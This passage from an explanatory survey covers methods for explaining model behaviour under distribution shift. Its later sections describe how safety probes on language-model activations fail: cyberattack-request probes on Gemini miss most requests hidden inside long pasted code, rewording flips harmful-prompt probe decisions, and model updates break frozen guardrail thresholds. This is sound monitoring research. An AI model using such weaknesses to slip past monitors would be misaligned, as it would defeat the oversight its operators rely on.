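That result is limited evidence, because Zhou and colleagues define the true contributions by the causal order. The other order may also be possible for mechanisms, which by assumption can change on their own. For example, a hospital might adopt a looser definition of pneumonia a year before its mix of patients changes. The ordered split is still useful because it measures how much the new definition reduces accuracy among the hospital's current patients. If the two orders give very different shares, an investigator should report both.

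In simulations, the 2021 method identified the right causes when the causal graph was correct, but not when arrows were wrong or missing. With about 30 observations, it was unreliable even with the correct graph.

#### Estimating accuracy on data that never existed

The middle two rows of the accuracy table describe mixtures of old and new data that nobody observed. Zhang and colleagues estimate them by reweighting the old cases. Suppose 20% of the patients in a hospital's old data were over 75, compared with 40% in its new data. Counting each patient over 75 in the old data twice, and each younger patient 0.75 times, reproduces the new age distribution. With many variables, the weights come from classifiers trained to tell old cases from new ones. Reweighting works only if the old data contain every kind of case found in the new data.

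One test used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Zhang and colleagues trained it on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many of the older patients, and applied it to four hospitals in the South, with only 250 Southern patients available. Because of the removal, they knew that age should explain part of any loss of accuracy. The model's Brier score, which is the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366 in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of the rise, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. After they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

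The share of a change attributed to each source depends on which variable causes which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a linear model's squared error rises by exactly the same amount in two situations. In the first, x causes y and the distribution of x changes, so the whole increase should be attributed to x. In the second, y causes x and the distribution of y changes, so the whole increase should be attributed to y. Which situation is the real one can't be determined from the size of the error.

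Their second medical case shows how the attribution can depend on this choice. They trained tumour classifiers on microscope images from each of five hospitals and tested each classifier on the other four. They attributed most of the lost accuracy to a change in the images, and little to a change in the label given the image. They drew the arrow from image to label because pathologists label the images by looking at them. But a tumour also affects how the tissue looks, and someone who drew the arrow from label to image would divide the loss between different mechanisms. Their graph also treats the whole image as a single variable, so the result can't separate a difference in staining from a difference in scanners or in the tissue itself.

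### Harder cases, changed outcomes and unfamiliar cases

Reweighting fails when some new cases resemble nothing in the old data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make such cases a separate part of the answer, and they don't need a causal graph. Call the old data P and the new data Q. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss, or error, on cases with inputs x under the old outcome relation, and R_Q(x) the same under the new one. We can compare R_P and R_Q only at inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

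s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

The rise in average loss is then the sum of three parts.

| Part | Formula | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | The new data contain more of the cases that the model already found difficult |
| Changed outcome relation | E_S[R_Q − R_P] | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes |
| Unfamiliar cases | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | The model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the old data |

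To estimate S, they train a classifier to predict whether each case came from the old dataset or the new one. Each case gets more weight the more it looks like cases from the other dataset. They then average the model's loss over the weighted cases.

In the paper's main example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. A shift toward harder cases of familiar kinds accounted for 0.78 percentage points of the drop, a change in how the inputs relate to employment for 6.29, and unfamiliar cases for 1.35. The standard errors were around one point or less, so only the 6.29-point contribution is clearly distinguishable from zero.

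Cai and colleagues had created this change by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland are more educated on average, and education affects employment, so two people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job depending on their state. When Cai and colleagues added education and trained a new model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. The apparent concept shift was largely a change in the distribution of a latent factor, education, rather than a difference in how employment works in Maryland.

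The method also distinguished between two versions of a sampling problem. When the training data contained nobody over 25, unfamiliar cases accounted for 17.21 points of the loss in the general population, and the other two parts were close to zero. When older people were present but underrepresented, unfamiliar cases accounted for 5.15 points and harder familiar cases for 2.03. The second problem is easier to remedy because a developer can reweight the existing data. Doing so raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

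#### Using learned features instead of inputs

The same decomposition works if x is replaced by any function of the data, including a network's internal representation. Cai and colleagues used the last hidden layer of networks that classify land use in satellite images. The training images came from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that also trains the network to make its features look the same in both periods.

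| Part of the lost accuracy | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar features | 2.82 points | 0.25 points |
| Changed outcome given the features | −0.04 points | 5.29 points |
| Unfamiliar features | 4.62 points | 1.49 points |

As intended, differences in the features reduced accuracy much less with DANN. But the same features now corresponded to different kinds of land use in the two periods, and DANN did no better overall on the later images. Someone who checked only whether the representation had shifted would have preferred the DANN network. The table shows only that the features' relation to the outcome was stable over this shift under ordinary training, not what either network's features track.

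### Finding the features behind a concept shift

A large middle term in Cai and colleagues' decomposition doesn't show which inputs have a new relation to the outcome. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for a short list of them. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model and learns a correction to it from the new data:

g(E[y given x]) = h(x) + Σ δ_j x_j.

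Here h(x) is the old model's prediction, and g converts the new average outcome to the same scale, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The coefficient δ_j is the correction for feature j. SGShift chooses the coefficients that minimise the average loss on the new data plus a penalty, λ Σ |δ_j|. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, leaving the features most useful for correcting the old model.

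Two additions help avoid attributing the change to the wrong features. The old model may have been wrong about a feature from the start, so one version fits both a correction shared by the old and new data and a correction specific to the new data, and counts only the second. Another version gives every feature a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no further relation to the outcome. It keeps a feature only if the feature is clearly more useful than its copy.

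Lyu and colleagues tested the method on hospital data in which they had changed how selected features related to the outcome. When few features had changed, the knockoff version separated them from the others with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.99. It missed more of the changed features under stricter control of false discoveries. In one set of tests on diabetes patients, it found only 21% of them.

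They then used the method on models that predict which COVID-19 patients will be admitted to hospital. The old data covered 11,268 patients diagnosed before 2022, and the new data covered 2,219 diagnosed in January 2022, early in the Omicron wave. Respiratory failure was the top feature for every type of model they tried, and its correction was negative. It had become less strongly associated with admission, so the old models overestimated the risk for patients who had it. This agrees with other evidence that Omicron infected lung cells less readily than the earlier Delta variant.

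The agreement makes the finding plausible, but vaccination and admission policies could also have changed the association. Lyu and colleagues' second application of SGShift is to lupus and gene expression. There they state that the method tests for differences in prediction and isn't designed to identify direct causal biological mechanisms.

The correction also doesn't prove that the old model relied on respiratory failure. A negative coefficient means that lowering the prediction for patients with respiratory failure improves it. The model could have given too much weight to respiratory failure itself, or to another feature that these patients share and the correction doesn't fully capture. Because respiratory failure is a named input, a controlled test on the old model can settle the question.

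### When the outcomes have not arrived

All the accuracy methods need outcomes from the new period. Without them, a bank can still ask why its model is approving more loans.

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) answer that question with decision trees in *ShapShift*. A decision tree sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions into a leaf, which holds a prediction. The mean prediction therefore depends only on the proportion of yes answers at each question, among the cases that reach it. When the data shift, these proportions change. ShapShift replaces the old proportions with the new ones and assigns each change a Shapley value.

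A hypothetical decision tree approves 10% of applicants without a job, 50% of employed applicants earning under $50,000 and 90% of employed applicants earning more. The share of applicants with a job then rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of employed applicants in the higher income group falls from 50% to 25%.

| Proportion employed | Proportion of those with higher income | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
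| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The rise in employment contributes (0.12 + 0.10) / 2 = +0.11, and the fall in income contributes −(0.06 + 0.08) / 2 = −0.07. The approval rate rose by only 0.04 because these two larger effects partly cancelled.

For a neural network, ShapShift grows a separate tree that imitates the relevant part of the network's behaviour. The tree is only an approximation, because the network's average prediction within a leaf may also differ between the two periods. ShapShift reports the effect of these differences as an unexplained remainder, and the size of this remainder depends heavily on how the tree is grown. For one network that predicts diabetes, a ten-leaf tree grown in the standard way left 73% of the shift unexplained, while a tree of the same size grown to reduce the remainder left 8.1%.

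Bewley and colleagues also tested the method on 250 shifts in American census data, each between two random combinations of state and year from 2014 to 2018. The models predicted five things, including employment, income and commuting time. Using trees with only eight leaves, the method left an average of less than 6% of the shift unexplained for each type of model. It always explained the whole shift when the model was itself a single tree.

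More than one explanation can leave a small remainder. If two features are closely correlated, one tree may split on the feature that the model uses and another on its correlate, and both may explain nearly the whole shift. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the remainder ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% depending on which tree's splits were used. ShapShift uses the tree with the smallest remainder.

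#### Comparing feature attributions

*Explanation Shift* uses the model's feature attributions instead of its mean prediction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute Shapley attributions for a set of old cases that the model was not trained on.
2. Compute them for the new cases.
3. Train a second classifier, the detector, to tell the old attributions from the new ones.
4. If the detector's AUROC is clearly above 0.5, examine its coefficients to see which features' attributions differ.

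Comparing attributions can reveal changes that are missed by looking at the predictions or at each feature separately. Suppose a model adds two features. In the old data, the first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the attributions for both features change. In another test, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while their individual distributions stayed the same. With 50,000 samples, standard tests on each feature found nothing, but tests on the attributions of a model trained to predict the product of the two features easily detected the change.

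The method can also ignore harmless shifts. If a model gives no weight to an independent feature, that feature's attributions stay at zero however much its values change, whereas a detector trained on the raw inputs would flag the change.

The features' independence matters in that example because *Explanation Shift* defines the contribution of a set of features by the model's average output among cases that share those features' values. Under this definition, a feature the model doesn't use can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use, as in the two-feature model that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum discuss. A change in the unused feature's attributions then shows that the data changed, not that the model relies on that feature. Without outcomes, the detector also can't establish whether the model has become less accurate.

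### Labels, causal graphs and overlap

| Method | What it explains | New outcomes needed? | Causal graph needed? | Overlap needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing mechanisms | A change in a variable | Only if the outcome is one of the variables | Yes | Yes, or the estimated mechanisms must extrapolate |
| Shapley shares of performance | A change in average loss | Yes | Yes | The old data must cover the new cases |
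| Three-part decomposition | A change in average loss | Yes | No | Some cases must be common to both |
| SGShift | A changed outcome relation | Yes | No | The old model must be a fair guide to the old outcome relation for the new cases |
| ShapShift | A change in the mean prediction | No | No | Both datasets need cases at each question |
| Explanation shift | A change in attributions | No | No | No |

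The methods that make the fewest assumptions support the weakest causal conclusions. ShapShift needs no causal graph because it explains a calculation, the average of a model's predictions. It can show that the approval rate rose because more applicants had jobs, but not why more of them had jobs. Shapley shares of performance can attribute the change to a mechanism in the world if the causal graph supplied is correct.

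### What an attribution shows about the model

If an analysis attributes lost accuracy to a variable, that is weak evidence that the model uses the variable. Consider a model that does not receive a patient's age. It is right for 90% of patients under 75 and for 70% of older ones, whose illnesses are more complicated. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.80, and a correct analysis attributes the whole fall to age, even though the model doesn't use age. Zhang and colleagues make the same point when they include variables that the model never receives among the possible causes of a performance change.

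Changes in predictions are better evidence than changes in accuracy, because a frozen model's predictions can change only if its inputs do. If the attributions for income change and the model has a separate input for income, it is reasonable to hypothesize that the model relies on income, and a controlled test can check this. But the hypothesis is about a named feature, so we learn little from it about latent factors, which may be why the features changed.

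An example from ShapShift shows the difference. Bewley and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict house prices in California without giving it the average income of an area. Its mean prediction was $60,400 higher for high-income areas than for low-income ones. More than half of that difference came from two changes: more houses had over six rooms, and fewer of those large houses had more than one bedroom. This is an exact account of how the tree reached its predictions, but it omits income, which was used to choose the two groups. An investigator who didn't know how the groups were formed could conclude that the shift was in house size.

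With images, the gap is wider because the named features are pixels or the outputs of a network layer, which can change with either the disease or the scanner.

An investigator can narrow the gap by recording the latent factor and adding it to the analysis. Cai and colleagues' decomposition can use information that the model never received. The hospital with the pneumonia model could enter the scanner type from its records in place of the image. The decomposition would then separate the accuracy lost because the mix of scanners changed from the accuracy lost within each scanner type. If the hospital used the model's score instead of its loss, the same calculation would split the change in the mean score without needing outcome data.

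Even then, the part attributed to the mix of scanners would include the effects of any other differences between the patients on each scanner, so the hospital would still need to compare scanners among patients with similar disease severity.

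## Reading shifts in internal activations

A hospital can look up which scanner took an image, but a chatbot's operator has no record of whether a user means harm. When a factor isn't recorded, investigators often turn to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. If the model is frozen, its activations, like its scores, can change only if the inputs do, apart from small rounding errors.

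One layer of a large language model computes thousands of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), so investigators summarise them, usually as mean activations, probe scores, or sparse autoencoder features.

### Mean activations

The simplest summary is the average activation vector in each environment, μ(0) before the shift and μ(1) after it. A clear difference between the two shows that the inputs changed in a way that affects this layer, but not which factor changed. The mean would move if users asked about new topics, switched to another language or pasted in longer documents.

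The direction of the difference is more informative than its size. A linear probe gives each activation x the score w·x + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Its mean score therefore changes by

w · [μ(1) − μ(0)].

Only the part of the difference that lies along w affects the mean score. If w came from a probe for harmful requests, a difference along w would suggest that more requests were harmful, though another factor may have moved activations in the same direction. Opposite changes in activations can cancel, as they can with mean scores.

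### Probe scores and the length of a prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They need little extra compute because Gemini produces those activations anyway.

The simplest of them is a linear probe averaged over the prompt:

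f(S) = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j.

S is a prompt of n tokens, and x_j is the activation at token j. The probe flags the prompt if its score exceeds a threshold.

Averaging dilutes a short signal in a long input. In an invented example, a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. With 400 other tokens, the average is +0.2. With 900,000 other tokens, all code, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code with no harmful request.

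An attention probe tries to avoid this by giving some tokens more weight than others. In its simplest form the score is

f(S) = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j),

where y_j is the activation after some further processing, and q and v are learned. The exponential weighting, called a softmax, favours tokens that match q.

Kramár and colleagues write that this weighting over-triggers on long inputs, meaning that it flags harmless ones. The weights grow exponentially, so a few tokens that happen to resemble an attack could take most of the weight, even among a million harmless tokens. But in their measurements, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the long attacks. Every token has some positive weight, so hundreds of thousands of code tokens can still outweigh a short request.

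Replacing the softmax with the highest token score did cause over-triggering, since a longer prompt has more chances to contain an extreme value.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Softmax attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained with softmax, run with the highest token score | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
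| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Softmax attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The probes' scores therefore depended on length as well as on harmful intent. Length explains the plain average's failure better than the content of the requests does. The long attacks used different requests from the short ones and might have been harder to recognise for that reason, but other probes found nearly all of them.

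Gemini's activations also still contained the information, since an attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of the long attacks. A drop in a probe's score after a shift is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped encoding the concept, because the probe may just be bad at extracting it from the new inputs.

Kramár and colleagues created these shifts for a controlled test and chose them to resemble production. To make the long prompts, they placed requests before, after or between whole software repositories. They left long prompts out of most of the training because including them made it 22 times as expensive. The findings informed the probes that Google runs on Gemini.

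Real drift would be harder to interpret. If programmers began pasting whole repositories into a chatbot, the plain average would fall even if the same number of them asked for attacks. They might also start asking for different things. An investigator could compare prompts of similar length before and after the change, just as one would compare patients of similar severity.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

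A probe measures only the property it was trained to read. A sparse autoencoder requires no such choice in advance. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of thousands:

x ≈ Σ_f a_f d_f.

Here a_f is the activity of feature f, which is zero for most features, and d_f is that feature's direction in the layer. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. After a shift, an investigator can list the features whose activity changed and use their names as hypotheses about what changed in the inputs.

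Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether unfamiliar images activate unusual features. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of two frozen image classifiers and recorded the average features for each class. They then compared each new image's features with the average for its predicted class. For one classifier, this similarity distinguished familiar images from eight collections of unfamiliar ones with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. For the other classifier, the gap was smaller, with 0.896 for their method and 0.893 for the best existing one.

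Artificially corrupted images were easier to distinguish from normal images in earlier layers. In a two-dimensional map of the last layer's features, the two groups largely overlapped, so an investigator who looked only at that layer could miss the shift.

Karmacharya and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 name the features and judge whether the names of the most active ones fitted each image. They used 200 normal images, 200 of unfamiliar kinds, and 200 that showed known objects in an altered form. The names fitted the normal images more often than either other group, and the gap was larger in later layers.

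A poor fit can mean that a feature responds to something its name doesn't capture. These autoencoders also kept a fixed number of features active (128 or 384 out of 2,048, depending on the layer and the training setup for the first classifier), so even an image unlike anything in training had to activate that many. Karmacharya and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers is not causal evidence, since a mismatch in a late layer may have started in an earlier one.

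#### Rewording a prompt

Features can also change when the meaning barely changes. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered each of 1,000 prompts in six ways. They examined 27 sparse autoencoders from eight language models, always at the same word of the original text. Overlap is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either.

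| Change to the prompt | Overlap of active features | Newly active features, as a share of those active afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.383 | 46.2% |
| Distracting task added | 0.361 | 49.0% |
| Instruction added, such as to restate the request | 0.394 | 45.3% |
| Formatting added, such as a "Prompt:" label | 0.381 | 49.6% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.692 | 19.8% |
| A word replaced by one of the same type | 0.776 | 13.3% |

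In one prompt, about a woman named Maya buying concert tickets, the last kind of change was to rename her Olivia. On average, changes of this kind altered far fewer features than adding an unrelated sentence did.

If an app started putting a label before every request, about half of the active features could be new even though users still wanted the same things. This is a serious problem for reading drift from features. Averaging over many prompts would not remove the effect, because some features shift in a consistent direction. Mei and Ma selected the features that changed most consistently under some versions of an alteration, and those features changed in the same direction 95.2% of the time under new versions.

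Investigators can measure this effect by rewording stored prompts and recording which features change. They can also test where a change comes from. In the small Pythia model, blocking attention to an added irrelevant sentence reduced the change in features to 5.5% of its original size, so most of the change came from the model's processing of that sentence.

A large change in a feature need not affect anything computed from it. Mei and Ma trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts from the features of two models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and froze them. When a prompt changes, the probe's score changes by

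Σ_f w_f × (change in a_f),

with the features on a common scale. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect however much it changes. The rewordings left the probes' AUROC above 0.90 but changed 4.2% to 9.5% of their decisions.

Setting about 20 features per prompt back to their original values reversed 72.2% of the errors on reworded prompts for the Gemma probe and 71.8% for the Llama probe. Mei and Ma changed only the numbers going into the probe and left the language model's computation alone, so this shows what the probes used but not what Gemma or Llama used.

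### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

To find out whether a model uses an internal state, an investigator can change the state and let the model continue from there:

1. Run the model on an input and record the activation x at one layer.
2. Replace x with x + αv, where v is the direction to test and α sets the size of the change. Alternatively, copy in the activation from another run, as Datta and colleagues did with models that count letters.
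3. Run the remaining layers and record the new output.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same length, because any large enough change may disrupt the model.

If the output changes as expected for v but not for the random directions, the model uses information along v. This is the same controlled test, applied to a variable inside the model instead of to the input.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, applied this kind of test to hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. They asked seven language models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) 500 trivia questions each. Probes on the models' activations predicted which answers would be wrong, and the best AUROC for each model ranged from 0.583 to 0.726.

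They then took the difference between the mean activations for wrong and right answers as a direction. They added it at one layer, just before the model began its answer, using six strengths of up to three standard deviations either way. This corrected no wrong answers in any model.

The result shows that a direction can help detect errors without helping to correct them. It is weaker evidence that the models don't use the direction at all. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that changing one layer at one position may have been too limited. Correction is also a demanding test, because a direction that separates questions a model can answer from those it can't doesn't contain the missing facts. The model might still use such a direction to adjust how confident its answers sound. Roy and colleagues report how many wrong answers became right, not how many changed, so their result can't rule this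 out.

Roy and colleagues cite earlier research that used a related method, inference-time intervention, to make answers more truthful on a different set of questions. The failure therefore does not mean that every way of changing activations will fail.

Drift can supply the hypothesis for such a test. Suppose a chatbot refuses more requests after a shift, and the average activation of a feature with direction d has risen by 2. The investigator can subtract 2d from the activations for the new requests and rerun the model. If refusals return to their old rate, and subtracting random vectors of the same length has no such effect, the shift probably raised refusals through this feature. If refusals stay high, the feature may only have changed alongside whatever the model responded to. As with edited images, the altered activations may be ones that no real input produces.

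### When the model under the probe changes

Companies often update a language model without changing the probe or its threshold. The update can change the probe's scores even if users send exactly the same prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes in 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then ran the same test prompts through the old and new models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other seven.

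The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, falling from 0.917 to 0.911. An investigator who saw only the flags and did not know about the update could conclude that far more users were making harmful requests. A later update to the instruction-tuned version had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts detected from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

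AUROC misses these changes because it depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more scores cross the threshold. The flagging rate also depends on the spread of scores. In one set of 63 tests, changes in the mean and standard deviation of harmless prompts' scores accounted for the new flagging rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for the change in the mean alone.

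The overall size of a change in activations also does not predict its effect on a probe. Shire and Kim briefly trained Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. General training moved the mean activation for harmless prompts by 28.9 standard deviations, and safety training moved it by 51.2. Both shifts were almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with components along it of about 0.04 and 2.1 standard deviations, respectively. In the worst-affected layer, the probe flagged 1.6 times the intended share of harmless prompts after general training and 21 times after safety training.

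Most of the large rises came after an instruction-following model replaced a base model. In the second group of nine comparisons, which mostly involved models that already followed instructions, only three crossed either limit. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

Stored prompts can separate the effect of an update from the effect of drift. Write m_old(0) for the old model's mean probe score on prompts from before the shift, and m_new(1) for the new model's mean score on prompts from after it. Then

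m_new(1) − m_old(0) = [m_new(0) − m_old(0)] + [m_new(1) − m_new(0)].

The difference m_new(0) − m_old(0) comes from the update, because both models receive the same prompts. The rest of the shift, m_new(1) − m_new(0), comes from the inputs, since the model is the same. Without stored prompts or access to the old model, the investigator can't make this split.

Stored prompts can also help correct the threshold. When Shire and Kim reset it using the new model's scores on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the share flagged returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in the nine comparisons where they tested this. This corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't show that the probe still tracks only harmfulness.

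### Numerical noise on identical inputs

Even an unchanged model can produce slightly different activations for the same input, because computers round the results of their calculations. The rounding depends on the number format and can also depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied both for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. When the probes used activations from the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications differed between two runs. In a 32-bit format, changing the batch size alone altered none of 201,960 classifications.

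Noise matters more once the model starts generating text, because a tiny difference can change the next token, and everything after that is then computed from different text. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in 25% of outputs. Across all the settings, 2.76% of the probes' classifications at that position differed between runs. The rate was 12.87% where the text had diverged and 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched.

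Average accuracy at the twentieth token changed by only 0.31 percentage points, because the verdicts that flipped went almost equally in both directions. This kind of noise is therefore unlikely to explain a large change in a probe's mean score between two periods. It is a bigger problem for someone studying individual cases or a factor with a very small effect. Khatri's probes also had easier tasks than a safety probe with a strict threshold, which would probably be more sensitive to this noise.

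Noise can also coincide with drift. If a service gets busier in December, its servers may process larger batches just as its users' requests change. An investigator can measure the effect of the server settings by running the same stored prompts under the settings used before and during December. The investigator can also store the tokens the model wrote and run them all through the model again with the same batch size and number format. This removes rounding differences between the activations, but not the differences in wording that rounding had already caused.

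## How many shifts are needed and how they must differ

The hospital in the invented example needed only two shifts because its records supplied both factors, disease and scanner type. Often the records lack a factor that matters, or nobody has thought of it. An investigator must then recover the factors from the images before asking which ones the model tracks. Several theorems show when this is possible, but they require very different numbers of environments, mainly because they make different assumptions about what changes.

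### Why one environment is not enough

As before, let the latent factors z_1 to z_n produce an image x = h(z_1, ..., z_n), where h is unknown but smooth and invertible, so different factor values always give different images. Assume also that the factors are independent of each other. Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) is the task of recovering the factors from x alone. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this problem "seriously unidentifiable" when all the data come from one distribution.

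To see why, suppose we reduce each X-ray to two measurements, its brightness and the width of the heart. For each image, we find the percentile of its heart width among images of the same brightness. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every brightness, so percentile and brightness are independent. Together they determine both measurements exactly. They therefore look like two independent factors that produced the data, but neither has to correspond to disease or scanner type. If we instead start with heart width and find the percentile of brightness among images with the same heart width, we get a different pair that fits equally well.

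If h is linear, one environment is enough to recover independent factors, apart from their order and scale, as long as at most one of them is normally distributed. But disease affects which scanner a patient gets, so the factors in the hospital are not independent. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2024) explains that when factors are dependent, linear ICA recovers the independent noise behind them, which isn't enough to recover the factors themselves.

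### What more environments add

A second environment can rule out false solutions. Suppose the hospital replaces its scanners, and wide hearts become rarer among the bright images. If we assign percentiles to the new images using the old ones, those percentiles are no longer independent of brightness. We assume the true factors are still independent, so testing for independence in the new images distinguishes them from the false pair.

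Hyvärinen and colleagues worked out how many environments are enough. Their theorem uses the slope and curvature of the logarithm of each factor's density at a given value, so n factors give a list of 2n numbers for each environment. Subtracting a base environment's list from each of the others must give 2n lists of differences that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Including the base, that makes 2n + 1 environments, or 21 for ten factors.

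They call this the assumption of variability, and acknowledge that it is neither weak nor natural. It can fail no matter how many environments there are. If every factor is normally distributed and only its average changes, the curvature stays the same, so half of each list of differences is zero and the lists can't supply 2n independent directions. An investigator could then, at best, recover linear mixtures of the factors, such as "severity plus age" and "severity minus age".

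When the assumption holds, the investigator can find the factors by training a network:

1. Label each case with the environment it came from.
2. Make a second copy of the data with the labels shuffled.
3. Train the network to tell the real pairs of case and label from the shuffled ones, using a sum of terms that each depend on one learned feature and the label.

With unlimited data, the learned features are the true factors, except that each may be on a different scale.

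### Causal representation learning

Unlike ICA, which assumes independent factors, causal representation learning allows factors to affect one another. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, define it as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations such as pixels. They place data with unexplained shifts between passive observation and experiment, because something intervened on the system but nobody chose the changes.

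The shifts needed depend largely on the kind of intervention. A hard intervention cuts a factor off from its causes. For example, a hospital could assign scanners by lottery, so that severity no longer affected the choice. A soft intervention changes the relation between a factor and its causes without removing it, as when the hospital starts using portable scanners for moderately ill patients as well as the sickest.

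### Soft changes to several factors

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes assumptions that are closer to real drift than most. The changes can be soft, affect several factors at once, and have unknown targets. The mixing function h can be any smooth invertible function, as long as it stays the same.

Their first condition requires at least

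2n + m + 1

environments for n factors with m links. As in ICA, there are two numbers for each factor and one base environment. The extra number for each link describes how the two linked factors vary together. With ten factors and 15 links, the total is 20 + 15 + 1 = 36.

Two factors are linked if they are still dependent when all the other factors are known, so there can be more links than causal arrows. Suppose that age and disease severity both affect the strength of the X-ray beam, because they affect which machine the patient gets. This gives two arrows but three links, because age and severity are dependent once we know the beam strength. For example, a young patient imaged with the settings of a portable machine is probably very ill. Three factors with three links need ten environments.

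Even then, each recovered factor could be a mixture of all three. Ng and colleagues add a second condition to find the direction of the arrows, which raises the total to

3n + 3m + t − 2s + 1,

where t is the number of triangles of linked factors and s is the number of factors that affect no other factor. In the example, this is 9 + 9 + 1 − 2 + 1 = 18. Age and severity can now be recovered separately, but the recovered beam strength may still contain age and severity. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a model's score tracks the disease or the machine.

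The theorem also assumes continuous factors, normally distributed noise and nonlinear relations between the factors. Ng and colleagues tested it only in simulations with three latent factors.

### Far fewer environments, with hard changes

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) requires a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, but it assumes that h is linear and that the factors affect each other linearly. In each environment, the intervention must hold several unknown factors constant, removing both the influence of their causes and their own random variation. The investigator also needs an undisturbed environment at two noise levels, and the ratio between the two levels must differ for each factor.

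With a linear h, each factor moves the data along its own fixed direction. If a factor is constant in some environment, its direction disappears from the variation there. To find a factor's direction, Lee and colleagues take the environments where the factor varies and look for the directions they all share. If only one direction remains, it belongs to that factor.

#### The separation condition

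This procedure works if, for each pair of factors, one environment has an intervention on the first but not the second, and another has an intervention on the second but not the first. In this model, an intervention makes a factor constant. The table gives two invented patterns for three factors.

| Environment | Factors moved in the pattern that works | Factors moved in the pattern that fails |
|---|---|---|
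| A | Severity, scanner | Severity, scanner |
| B | Severity, age | Severity, age |
| C | Scanner, age | Severity, scanner, age |

In the pattern that works, A moves severity and the scanner, B moves severity and age, and C moves the scanner and age. This separates every pair, because for any two factors, one environment moves the first but not the second, and another moves the second but not the first. Within C, the scanner and age are constant but severity still varies, so severity's direction is the only one left.

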